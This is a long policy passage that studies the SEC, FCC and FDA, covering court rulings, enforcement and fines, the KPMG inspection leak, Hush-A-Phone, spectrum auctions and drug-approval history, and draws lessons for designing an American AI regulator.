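Senior officials might matter more than either group suggests. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) called the research on ordinary staff inconclusive and turned to a less studied risk at the top of the agency. According to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the enforcement division had three leaders in the year to July 2026, one of whom, David Woodcock, came from a law firm partnership. A director's priorities affect every case, but neither study measures them.

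### Two court rulings

The SEC must consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and the raising of capital. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule because the SEC had not met this duty. The rule let shareholders who had held at least 3% of a company for three years put their own board candidates on the company's ballot papers. Congress had expressly authorised such a rule the year before, so the SEC had the power to make it.

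The court objected to the SEC's reasoning, saying that the agency had not estimated some of the costs or explained why it couldn't, had relied on thin evidence that the rule would improve companies' performance, and had not properly answered the objection that unions and pension funds would use the rule to extract concessions. The SEC did not appeal, and it strengthened the role of its economists. From 2015, many large companies voluntarily adopted similar election rules under pressure from shareholders, often with the same thresholds. Those companies could evidently bear the costs, though that doesn't show that a compulsory rule would have suited every company.

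An AI regulator with a similar duty would have a harder time, because nobody has data on how often a given safety test would prevent a catastrophe, whereas economists can at least study past board elections. A statute could require the regulator to consider costs but let it rely on expert judgement where numbers are unavailable. That would also make mistaken rules somewhat harder to overturn in court.

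In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a defendant is entitled to a jury when the SEC seeks a civil penalty for securities fraud. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, tried him before one of its own judges, and ordered him and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty. The Court reasoned that the penalty is meant to punish and that the charge closely resembles fraud under the common law. The SEC must now take such cases to a federal court unless the defendant settles.

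Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, cited a report that the SEC had won about 90% of its contested cases in-house but 69% in court. The two sets of cases probably differed, because the agency chose which ones to keep in-house, but if they were alike, moving to court would cut the expected penalty by almost a quarter. The SEC had also been sending most contested fraud cases to court before the ruling. Defendants would argue that the lower rate is a sign of fairer hearings.

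The ruling reaches beyond securities, and telephone companies used it to challenge their fines from the Federal Communications Commission. For AI, the result would probably depend on the offence. Lying about a safety test looks like fraud and would require a jury. Refusing to submit a model for testing has no obvious equivalent in the common law, and the Court did not overrule a 1977 decision that let the government fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury. A legislature that wants quick penalties might therefore impose them for breaches of specific duties rather than for deception in general.

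### Inspecting the auditors, and the KPMG leak

The SEC relies on private auditors to check most companies' accounts. Companies hire their own auditors, who therefore have a reason to keep them happy. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, and fees on public companies and brokers fund it. Some proposals to have private verifiers check AI developers have a similar structure.

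The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose audits, read the working papers and question the auditors. The board publishes serious faults in individual audits without naming the client. Criticism of a firm's general quality control stays confidential if the firm fixes the problem within a year, which gives the firm a reason to act quickly but leaves investors uninformed in the meantime.

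Audit firms don't know which of their audits the PCAOB will inspect, so they have to do all of them carefully. KPMG got around this by finding out in advance. After its audits did badly in the 2014 inspections, it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB in 2015, and he brought a confidential list of planned inspections with him. Another PCAOB employee, Cynthia Holder, joined KPMG soon after. A third, Jeffrey Wada, was still at the board and hoping for a job at KPMG when he passed Holder information about the 2016 and 2017 inspections. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived.

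The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner learned that her audit was on the list and reported it. The firm dismissed those involved and in 2019 paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams. This case fits critics' fears about the revolving door, whereas the trial lawyers in deHaan and colleagues' study mostly seemed to get tougher. The difference may be due to what the employers wanted. A law firm that wants a skilled litigator benefits from a lawyer's strong record, but KPMG benefited from secrets that were useful only while the PCAOB still relied on them.

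AI evaluations are open to the same abuse, because a tester who moves to a developer may remember many of the test questions. Waiting periods between jobs would help, but regularly replacing the questions is probably better, because it also protects against leaks by people who never change jobs.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the end of protected commissioners

Five commissioners lead the SEC, serving staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. For decades, lawyers assumed that the president could dismiss commissioners only for serious failings, although the SEC's founding law contains no such limit. That assumption was the main legal basis for calling the agency independent.

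President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that courts had at first applied that precedent broadly to boards with several members.

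The majority reasoned that officials who enforce the law use the president's power, and that voters can hold the president responsible only if he can dismiss those officials. It added that officials shielded from the president often become more subservient to Congress. Correia's findings give this second argument some support, since companies seem to have gained leniency through members of Congress while the SEC was formally independent. But the ruling leaves that route open and adds another through the White House, where a company needs to persuade fewer people.

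Slaughter argued that Congress could reasonably protect some officials and had relied on the precedent when it designed many agencies. The Court answered that her test would let Congress shield almost any department. It left open the position of the Federal Reserve. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* describes how the Fed fared better in a related case, *Trump v. Cook*.

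The SEC was already close to the White House by then. In February 2025 Trump had ordered independent agencies to send their important rules to his office for review, and the SEC's last Democratic commissioner, Caroline Crenshaw, left in January 2026. No more than three commissioners can belong to the same party, but the president doesn't have to fill the other seats. The president can now fire a commissioner for pursuing a company with friends in the White House, and commissioners may understand this without being warned.

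Under the ruling, if Congress lets an American AI regulator make rules, sue and fine, the president will almost certainly be able to remove its leaders at will. The Court accepted that an agency which "exercises no part of the executive power" may be different, and it cited an older case that distinguished enforcing the law from investigating and informing. Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of an institute that only tests models and publishes results, and give the power to punish to another body. The president could still tell that body to ignore the institute's findings, but would have more trouble keeping them from the public.

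## The Federal Communications Commission

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has regulated American telephone companies and users of the airwaves since 1934. Like the SEC, it has five commissioners, whom the president can almost certainly dismiss at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The SEC can go to court itself to collect a fine, but the FCC has to ask the Justice Department to sue, and the department often doesn't.

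### Licences, rules and fines

The commission's strongest tool is the licence. A broadcaster or mobile network needs one for the frequencies it uses, and the commission can attach conditions to it, refuse to renew it or, in extreme cases, revoke it. Companies that carry telephone calls for the public are "common carriers", which must offer just and reasonable terms. Traditionally they filed public lists of prices and conditions, called tariffs, and the commission could strike down an unreasonable one. The commission also writes rules for whole industries and fines companies that break them.

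To fine a company, the commission first investigates and sends it a notice of the alleged breach. After the company has had a chance to reply, the commission can issue an order. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the company then has two options. It can pay and ask an appeals court to review the order, but the judges will largely accept the commission's findings of fact. Or it can refuse to pay and wait to see whether the Justice Department sues within five years. If the department sues, it must prove the whole case from the beginning, before a jury if the company wants one. Until the department wins, the commission may not hold the unpaid fine against the company in its other decisions.

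Because the process takes so long, both sides often prefer to settle. Even a proposed fine can have some effect. The commission proposed to fine AT&T $100 million for misleading customers about "unlimited" data (Fortune, 2015). AT&T fought the fine but had already changed its plans in response to the commission's complaints.

### Hush-A-Phone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped on to a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) reports that about 40,000 were in use in 1950, compared with more than 35 million telephones in AT&T's Bell System. AT&T's tariffs banned any attachment that the telephone company had not supplied, and customers who kept one risked losing their service. In December 1948 the cup's manufacturer asked the FCC to declare the ban unlawful.

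The commission took seven years to decide, including four after the final oral argument, and then ruled for AT&T. It accepted that the cup gave users valuable privacy and did no physical damage to the network. But the cup made the speaker sound quieter and less clear at the other end of the line, which the commission counted as a harm to the public that outweighed the privacy.

A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1956. In *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, Bazelon (1956), writing for the court, pointed out that a caller could get the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T did not object to. Because the muffling affected only the two people on the call, the court held that customers were entitled to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

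Bazelon also criticised the system because AT&T's rivals in effect needed premarket approval from the commission to sell competing equipment, while AT&T could sell its own until the commission told it to stop. The commission had even disregarded one of the cup's advantages, a quieter line, because customers could get switches from AT&T that did the same job.

Stigler expected industries to ask their regulators for this sort of protection from rivals, but it is harder to show that the decision meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The court gave a reasonable account of the public interest, the commission's decision departed from it in AT&T's favour, and AT&T certainly wanted that result. But AT&T is only known to have pursued it by arguing its case openly at a hearing, as any company may, and Tran's history contains no evidence of secret pressure or promised jobs.

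Some of the commission's conduct is also hard to explain as capture. The head of its Common Carrier Bureau formally objected to the initial decision in AT&T's favour. The commissioners rejected part of AT&T's evidence, including a claim that the clumsy cup would cause people to leave their telephones off the hook. They relied heavily on an earlier ruling that telephone companies should install the connections for recording devices. They may simply have shared AT&T's belief that one company should be responsible for everything attached to the network. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if it learned about safety mainly from the largest developers and came to see their methods as the only safe ones.

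After the court's ruling, the commission ordered AT&T to allow harmless devices, but AT&T changed its tariffs as little as it could and kept its ban on anything with an electrical connection to the network. It then threatened customers who used the Carterfone, a device that linked a telephone to a two-way radio. In 1968, almost 20 years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint, the commission ruled for the Carterfone's inventor and found that the tariff had been unlawful all along. If the commission was captured in the 1950s, the capture was probably of the weak kind, since the same agency eventually helped to end AT&T's monopoly.

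### Selling the airwaves

The commission handled spectrum auctions much better. For decades it had given licences away, at first through hearings at which applicants argued about who would serve the public best. In the 1980s it used lotteries for many mobile licences, which attracted speculators who hoped to resell them. The economist Ronald Coase had argued for selling licences as early as 1959. Congress authorised auctions in August 1993, and the commission held the first in July 1994.

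Designing the spectrum auctions was difficult because the value of one licence depends on the others a company holds. A mobile network might pay much more for a Los Angeles licence if it also had one for San Francisco. If the government sells the licences one after another, a company bidding for the first has to guess whether it will get the second, and at what price.

Stanford economists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, who were advising the telephone company Pacific Bell, proposed a solution, and Preston McAfee, who was advising another bidder, proposed a similar one. The commission would offer all the licences at once, in repeated rounds, and keep the bidding open on every licence until nobody wanted to raise any bid. Companies could switch between licences as prices changed. To stop companies from waiting to see what others did, a bidder that was not active enough in the early rounds would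 lose some of its right to bid later.

Evan Kwerel, an economist on the commission's staff, had been interested in auctions for years and saw the merits of this design. The commission also hired John McMillan, an outside specialist, to assess the competing proposals, and researchers at Caltech tested the method in laboratory experiments. The first auction sold ten national paging licences for $617 million. Many other countries have since copied the design, and Milgrom and Wilson won the Nobel prize in economics in 2020.

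As with Hush-A-Phone, the commission relied on ideas from companies with money at stake, but this time it had people who could tell whether a proposal would serve the public and not only the bidder. Its task was also easier because rival bidders had reasons to attack each other's proposals, whereas AT&T had been close to a monopoly. Developers of frontier models compete, but they may well share an interest in lighter testing, so an AI regulator can't rely on them to expose weaknesses in each other's advice.

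The commission still made mistakes despite having good economists. In 1996 it let small companies pay for their licences in instalments. One of them, NextWave, bid about $4.7 billion and went bankrupt before paying most of it. The commission cancelled NextWave's licences, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that bankruptcy law barred a government agency from doing so merely because a company had failed to pay.

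### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block, slow or favour particular websites and services. The FCC tried to enforce it for more than 15 years, and the legal arguments were mostly about which of two 1996 definitions fit broadband, which has features of both. A "telecommunications service" carries information of the user's choice without changing it, and its provider is a common carrier under Title II of the Communications Act. An "information service" lets users store, process or retrieve information, and the commission has little power over it.

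Linebaugh (2022), in *Net Neutrality Law*, traces the first four of the main cases, and the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) covers the fifth:

| Case | Legal basis the commission claimed | Result and reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Comcast*, 2010 | "Ancillary" authority, meaning powers implied by its other duties | Lost, because it relied on broad policy goals and not on a specific duty |
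| *Verizon*, 2014 | Section 706 of a 1996 law, which tells it to encourage the spread of broadband | Mostly lost, because the bans on blocking and discrimination treated broadband companies as common carriers while it still classed them as information services |
| *USTA*, 2016 | Title II, after it reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service | Won, because the court deferred to its reading of the statute |
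| *Mozilla*, 2019 | The reverse classification, which it used to repeal most of the rules | Mostly won, for the same reason |
| Sixth Circuit, 2025 | Title II again, after another reclassification in 2024 | Lost, because the court read the statute for itself |

In the *Comcast* case, the commission found that Comcast had managed its network unreasonably but did not fine it. As the Congressional Research Service (2013) explains, the commission had never before used its 2005 policy statement on net neutrality as a basis for penalties. The court still ruled that the commission had no authority to enforce the statement's principles on the legal basis it had claimed. A regulator without a clear statutory power can therefore lose in court even when it imposes no penalty.

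The commission won in 2016 and 2019 with opposite readings of the same words because the same appeals court applied the *Chevron* doctrine both times. Under that doctrine, which the Supreme Court established in 1984, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they preferred another. The Supreme Court had applied the doctrine to broadband in 2005, in *Brand X*, and said that the commission could change its reading if it gave adequate reasons. The commission changed its reading after changes of leadership, in 2015, 2017 and 2024.

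In June 2024, two months after the last of these changes, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The case was about fishing boats, but the ruling covers federal agencies in general. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions and how courts review them, requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. A judge can consider an agency's view but no longer has to accept it when the text is unclear.

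The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Cincinnati, applied this to net neutrality on 2 January 2025. It reasoned that broadband companies "plainly" offer a capability for retrieving information, because they connect customers to other people's content. It therefore held that broadband is an information service and that the rules had no legal basis. It did not consider itself bound by *Brand X*, since that case had concerned a different order. Griffin, who wrote the opinion, *In re MCP No. 185*, complained that the commission's approach had been "anything but consistent". The court refused a rehearing in March 2025, according to *In re*, Law360's log of news about the case. In August, public interest groups decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, though they called the decision "spectacularly wrong".

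The court's impatience had some justification, because broadband companies had to plan for rules that came and went with the commission's leaders. But the new stability depends on a definition that Congress wrote when most people used dial-up internet, and only Congress can now easily change it. The companies may not have escaped regulation either, because federal appeals courts have held that the commission can't override state broadband rules where it has no authority of its own. California, New York and Washington already have such rules.

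*Loper Bright* makes the wording of any American AI statute more important. If Congress gave a regulator power over "frontier models" without defining them, a court would decide, perhaps years later, whether a new kind of system qualified. Congress can avoid much of this by explicitly telling the regulator to set and update a threshold. The Supreme Court accepted that a statute may delegate such choices. Judges would then mainly check whether the regulator had stayed within the delegation's limits and reasoned properly.

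### Fines for selling customers' locations

In 2018, news reports revealed that people had abused location data from mobile phones. The large American carriers had contracts with aggregators, companies that collected customers' locations and sold them to other businesses. The FCC investigated and concluded that the carriers had failed to protect the data as the law required. In 2024, it fined T-Mobile roughly $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million, or $196 million in total.

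The carriers paid and appealed. They argued that the fines violated their right to a jury, as the Supreme Court had held about the SEC's fraud penalties in *Jarkesy*. The appeals courts disagreed in 2025. The Fifth Circuit cancelled AT&T's fine because the commission had found the facts, declared the company guilty and set the punishment before any jury could hear the case. The Second Circuit and the D.C. Circuit upheld the others because a carrier that wanted a jury could have refused to pay and waited for the Justice Department to sue.

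That option was largely theoretical. The High Court Report, a podcast on the Supreme Court, reports the carriers' argument that none of them had received a jury trial in 47 years of this system. They also said no company wants to defy its main regulator, especially when the fine will damage its reputation whether or not the government sues.

The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the commission on 4 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution guarantees a jury before a court finally settles what a company owes, and that the FCC's orders don't settle that. The commission can't seize money, unpaid fines earn no interest, and its findings of fact carry no weight at a later trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026), the ruling treats the orders as merely statements of the commission's views. Justice Thomas agreed about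 the jury but would have given the carriers their money back, because they honestly believed they had to pay.

The commission kept its power to issue fines because the court ruled that they are not binding. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay. In the deterrence condition, the chance that a fine takes effect now depends more on whether the Justice Department will sue. If the department sues to collect half of all unpaid fines and wins 80% of those cases, a company that refuses to pay a $57 million fine faces an expected penalty of about $23 million, plus legal costs. It also keeps the use of its money in the meantime. Some companies will still pay to avoid a public trial, and large carriers have a further reason to pay because they often need the commission's goodwill for licences and mergers.

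The decision gives Congress a safe model for an AI regulator. The regulator could investigate and announce a fine quickly, as long as nobody had to pay before a trial. But it would then depend on the Justice Department's priorities, and be exposed to any political pressure there, unless Congress also let it bring its own lawsuits, as the SEC does.

### Robocall fines that nobody collected

Americans complain to the FCC about unwanted calls more than anything else. Many of these calls are robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice. The commission has imposed very large fines for illegal robocalls. According to records obtained by The Wall Street Journal in 2019 and reported by Fox News, the commission had ordered illegal robocallers and telemarketers to pay $208.4 million since 2015. The government had collected $6,790 of that, or about one dollar in every 30,000.

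The record has hardly improved since. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller* (2025) shows that the commission and the Justice Department collected nothing in 2024. It also lists ten sets of offenders whose unpaid fines the commission had referred to the department since 2018. By November 2023, the department had actively pursued two of the first nine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026).

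The Congressional Research Service also writes that the department "recovered" a $9.9 million penalty from an Idaho resident in 2024, which seems to contradict the FCC. The department had probably won a court judgment for that amount but had not received the money. In another case that year, a company that had carried billions of illegal calls accepted a $10 million penalty, but the order suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it.

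Witnesses at a Senate hearing blamed the Justice Department. Megan Brown, a lawyer representing the US Chamber of Commerce, said the commission's efforts "really run out of steam" without the department's help, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Agencies Need to do More on Robocalls, Senate Hears*. LegisTrack's *FCC Legal Enforcement Act* describes a bill, introduced in March 2025, that would let the commission itself sue for unpaid robocall fines if the department had not done so within 120 days. If Congress paid for more lawyers, this would help with cases the department ignores, but it would do little about callers who are abroad, have disappeared or have no money.

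Robocallers are unusually bad debtors, so the robocall figures probably overstate how hard it is to collect fines in other industries. A company that trains frontier models has a known address, investors and billions of dollars in assets, much like the mobile carriers, which paid their fines at once.

In January 2024 a political consultant, Steve Kramer, sent New Hampshire voters a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote in the coming primary. The commission fined him $6 million that September and referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department in December. Lingo Telecom, the telephone company that transmitted the calls, settled within months, agreeing to pay $1 million and to check its customers' information more thoroughly. Lingo may have been more cooperative because, unlike Kramer, it needed to stay on good terms with the commission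 to remain in business.

The commission has since made more use of this kind of dependence. Telephone companies must register their plans for stopping illegal robocalls in an FCC database, and other companies must refuse calls from any company not listed there. In December 2024 the commission ordered more than 2,400 companies to correct their entries or explain themselves, and in August 2025 it removed about 1,400 companies from the database. It did not need a jury or the Justice Department to remove them.

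It isn't clear how much the removals have reduced illegal calls. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, although that total includes legal ones such as pharmacy reminders. Illegal callers often find another route after a crackdown. A large AI developer could not reappear under a new name so easily, but it needs no federal registration to sell a model, so an American regulator would have nothing to remove it from unless Congress required registration.

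## The Food and Drug Administration

A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. This power, called premarket approval, is the strongest on the ladder. The FCC often fails to collect its fines, but the FDA seldom needs to fine a drug company because it decides whether the company can sell its drug. Premarket approval also makes patients wait for good drugs, a drawback that the other two regulators' powers mostly avoid.

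### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and sold it as a sweet liquid medicine. Nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity, and the law didn't require it. According to *Elixirs, diluents* (1995), a medical history, 105 patients died. The FDA sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining medicine, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* notes that Massengill's only offence was the product's name, because the law reserved the word "elixir" for drugs containing ethanol.

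A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that its supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments by 1937. The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths that year therefore did more to speed the bill's passage than to shape its content. President Roosevelt signed the new act in June 1938. Companies now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but they could go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180.

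Thalidomide tested this arrangement in 1960, when the Merrell company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. As Global Health NOW recounts, the FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, eventually more than 10,000 worldwide, and Merrell withdrew its application. Even so, about 20,000 patients in the United States had taken thalidomide in an unregulated clinical trial, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

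Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. They gave the FDA more control over trials and ended approval by default, so a company now had to wait for the agency to approve its drug. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains that they also required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. This last requirement had little to do with the disaster, because thalidomide was an effective sedative and Kelsey had kept it off the market with the safety power of 1938. Senator Estes Kefauver had been campaigning for drug reform before the news from Europe, and the scandal helped pass his bill. Legislators in a hurry tend to pass a bill that is already written, so the contents of existing bills matter.

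### How the company has to make its case

The FDA gets involved years before a drug goes on sale. The company first tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the agency a plan for human trials. The agency has 30 days to object. It can also stop a trial later with an order called a clinical hold.

Human trials usually have three phases. Researchers first look for a safe dose in a small group, then look for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients, and finally compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. A company can ask the FDA in advance whether a trial's design is good enough. This makes it harder for either side to change the definition of success after seeing the results.

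The company then submits its results, the underlying data, details of its factories and a proposed label. The FDA's doctors, statisticians and chemists check the analysis, often by redoing it, and inspectors may visit the factories and trial sites. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 puts the average review of a new molecule or biological product at 7,849 staff hours, or nearly four people working full time for a year. For these products, the agency usually aims to finish within ten months of accepting the application for review, or within six months for drugs that get priority.

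At the end of its review, the agency approves the drug or sends a letter listing deficiencies that the company can try to fix before reapplying. According to preliminary figures, the FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones from fiscal 2024 on the first attempt.

A drug stays off the market if the evidence for it is unclear, so the company pays for the trials and has a strong incentive to run them quickly. The FDA doesn't need to repeat the trials, but it needs people who can recognise a bad one.

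The amount of proof the FDA demands has changed over time. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* gives the traditional standard as at least two well-controlled trials. But Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that approvals since 2017 have most often had one supporting study. A single study can be reasonable when a disease is rare or a drug's effect is very large, and Congress has allowed approval on one trial with supporting evidence since 1997. Even so, the agency can demand much more or less proof under the same legal power, depending on who runs it.

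### Vioxx and the 2007 amendments

Even good trials miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case. The FDA therefore also needs powers over drugs already on the market, and until 2007 these were weak.

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In 2000 a large trial found about four times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The FDA wanted a warning on the label but had to negotiate the wording with Merck, and the label did not change until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found roughly twice the risk of heart attack and stroke compared with a placebo. David Graham, an FDA safety official, estimated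 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck disputed the estimate, which extrapolated from trials to millions of users.

An FDA official told the Senate in 2005 that the agency could not dictate a label. It could have started proceedings to withdraw approval, but those are slow and would have taken the drug from patients it suited. In terms of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, the FDA had persuasion at the bottom, a ban at the top and too little between them. Congress added the middle in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007:

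| Action on a drug already on sale | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Change the label | Negotiate with the company | Order a change because of new safety information |
| Obtain a new study | Require one in a few situations, such as fast-track approvals based on early signs of benefit; otherwise ask | Also require one to investigate a serious risk |
| Punish a company that neglects a required study | No specific fine | Fine of up to $250,000 per violation, and up to $10 million if it continues |

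Companies made more progress on their studies after the act. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported research by Kevin Fain of Johns Hopkins, who found that the share of expected studies that companies had not started fell from more than half before the new powers to about 44% in 2011. The FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* shows that by late 2024 the agency had closed 98% of the studies that were open in 2007. However, this took 17 years, a long wait for safety information, and "closed" includes studies that the agency released companies from doing. In its drug centre, which had nearly all of the studies, companies completed 72% and the agency released 26%.

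The results for newer studies are mixed. *Many Drug Companies Fail to Conduct Timely Safety Checks on Medicines* (Emery, 2017) describes an analysis of 614 studies that the FDA ordered in 2009 and 2010. The analysis found that 20% never started and 9% were delayed. FDA officials replied that some of the missing studies might have started and then ended, and that scientific advances can make a study unnecessary. A later analysis, summarised in RAPS's *Study*, examined 370 drugs, but only 59 had studies that it counted. Companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten of those 59 drugs.

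*FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the most recent official figures, which show that 70% of open required studies were on schedule in fiscal 2024, compared with 80% of those that companies had agreed to do voluntarily. Of the studies set in 2018, companies had completed 35% of the required ones and 69% of the voluntary ones. A legal duty alone therefore doesn't get a study finished. The figures don't show that compulsion slows studies down, because the FDA has to use its legal powers for some of the hardest work, including trials in children and long safety studies, while companies may volunteer for easier tasks.

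Weak enforcement is probably part of the reason some companies neglect required studies. In RAPS's *FDA disputes article*, an FDA spokesperson confirmed that the agency had warned companies but had not fined any for this in the ten years after the act. A large safety trial can easily cost more than $10 million, so a company that cared only about money might skip it even if it expected the maximum fine. The FDA could threaten to withdraw the drug, but doctors and patients may depend on it by then.

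Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, examined whether the act made the agency respond faster to danger. They followed 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019 and recorded the first safety withdrawal, new boxed warning (the most serious kind) or safety announcement for each. They found no statistically significant change in the time to first action. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, but this figure leaves out drugs whose dangers took longer to emerge. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the act's effect from that of other changes over the same period.

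The power to demand studies later may also make the agency less strict at the start. Undark's *Approve First, Ask Questions Later* quotes Sidney Wolfe of the campaign group Public Citizen, who thought this had happened. Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, is an example. Hilzenrath (2026) recounts in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that FDA experts had argued against approving it, partly because the safety data were limited. The agency approved it in 2021 on condition that the company ran a long safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the company had enrolled 21. The FDA also identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused, and in April 2026 it proposed to withdraw approval.

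### The request to Sarepta

The FDA can often get a drug off the market without using its formal powers. Sarepta Therapeutics sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Two patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment, and in June 2025 the company stopped supplying Elevidys to such patients. Then a 51-year-old man died in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy.

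On Friday 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys and placed a clinical hold on the company's trials for another muscle disease, limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. Sarepta refused to stop shipments, saying it had seen no new safety problem in patients who could walk and would keep supplying them, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *ELEVIDYS Update* (2025). Its shares fell 36% that day, according to RTTNews' *FDA Suspends Sarepta's Gene Therapy Trials After Deaths*.

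The refusal lasted three days. On Monday Sarepta Therapeutics (2025) announced a "voluntary" pause in shipments, starting the following evening. According to BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*, one of the company's reasons was the need for a good working relationship with the regulator.

The FDA had several formal powers to back its request. It can suspend the licence of a biological product that endangers health, and can order a recall if the danger is immediate. It had just stopped the other trials, which showed it was willing to act. Sarepta also needed the agency to agree a new safety label for Elevidys and to approve its future products. The fall in the share price added pressure, but investors were also reacting to the death and the halted trials, so we can't tell how much of the fall the request caused.

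Sarepta had wanted to keep treating patients who could walk, and for them the pause was short. The FDA investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy who had received Elevidys, concluded that the therapy had not caused it, and allowed shipments for patients who could walk to resume on 28 July. In November it added a boxed warning and limited the drug to those patients, so Sarepta's distinction between patients who could walk and those who could not turned out to be reasonable. But a temporary stop did less harm than a mistake might have, and the FDA obtained it faster than it could have through a contested suspension.

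OpenAI gave way to the White House over GPT-5.6 in much the same way. But Sarepta could look up which powers the FDA would use next, what the agency would have to show, and how to challenge the decision, while OpenAI could only guess from what had just happened to Anthropic.

### Fees, future jobs and Aduhelm

Drug companies pay for most of the FDA's reviews of their products through fees. Congress introduced the fees in 1992, after years of complaints about slow reviews, and the FDA promised to meet deadlines in return. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*, the agency spent $1.360 billion from fees and $399 million from general taxation on drug review in fiscal 2025, so companies paid about 77%.

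The design of the FDA's user fees removes the most obvious danger, because a company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and the agency pools the money. About 80% of the planned revenue comes from annual charges on drugs already approved. The more serious concern is that Congress must renew the programme every five years, and the FDA first negotiates the programme's goals, which are mostly about speed, with the industry. A reviewer facing a deadline may find it easier to approve a doubtful drug than to write a detailed refusal. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems than others, although the FDA disputed some of the data.

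The prospect of industry jobs may also influence FDA reviewers. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (who later ran the FDA centre that confronted Sarepta) traced 55 FDA doctors who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work for or advise drug companies. The study did not test whether those reviewers had been lenient. deHaan and colleagues tested for such leniency at the SEC and mostly found the opposite.

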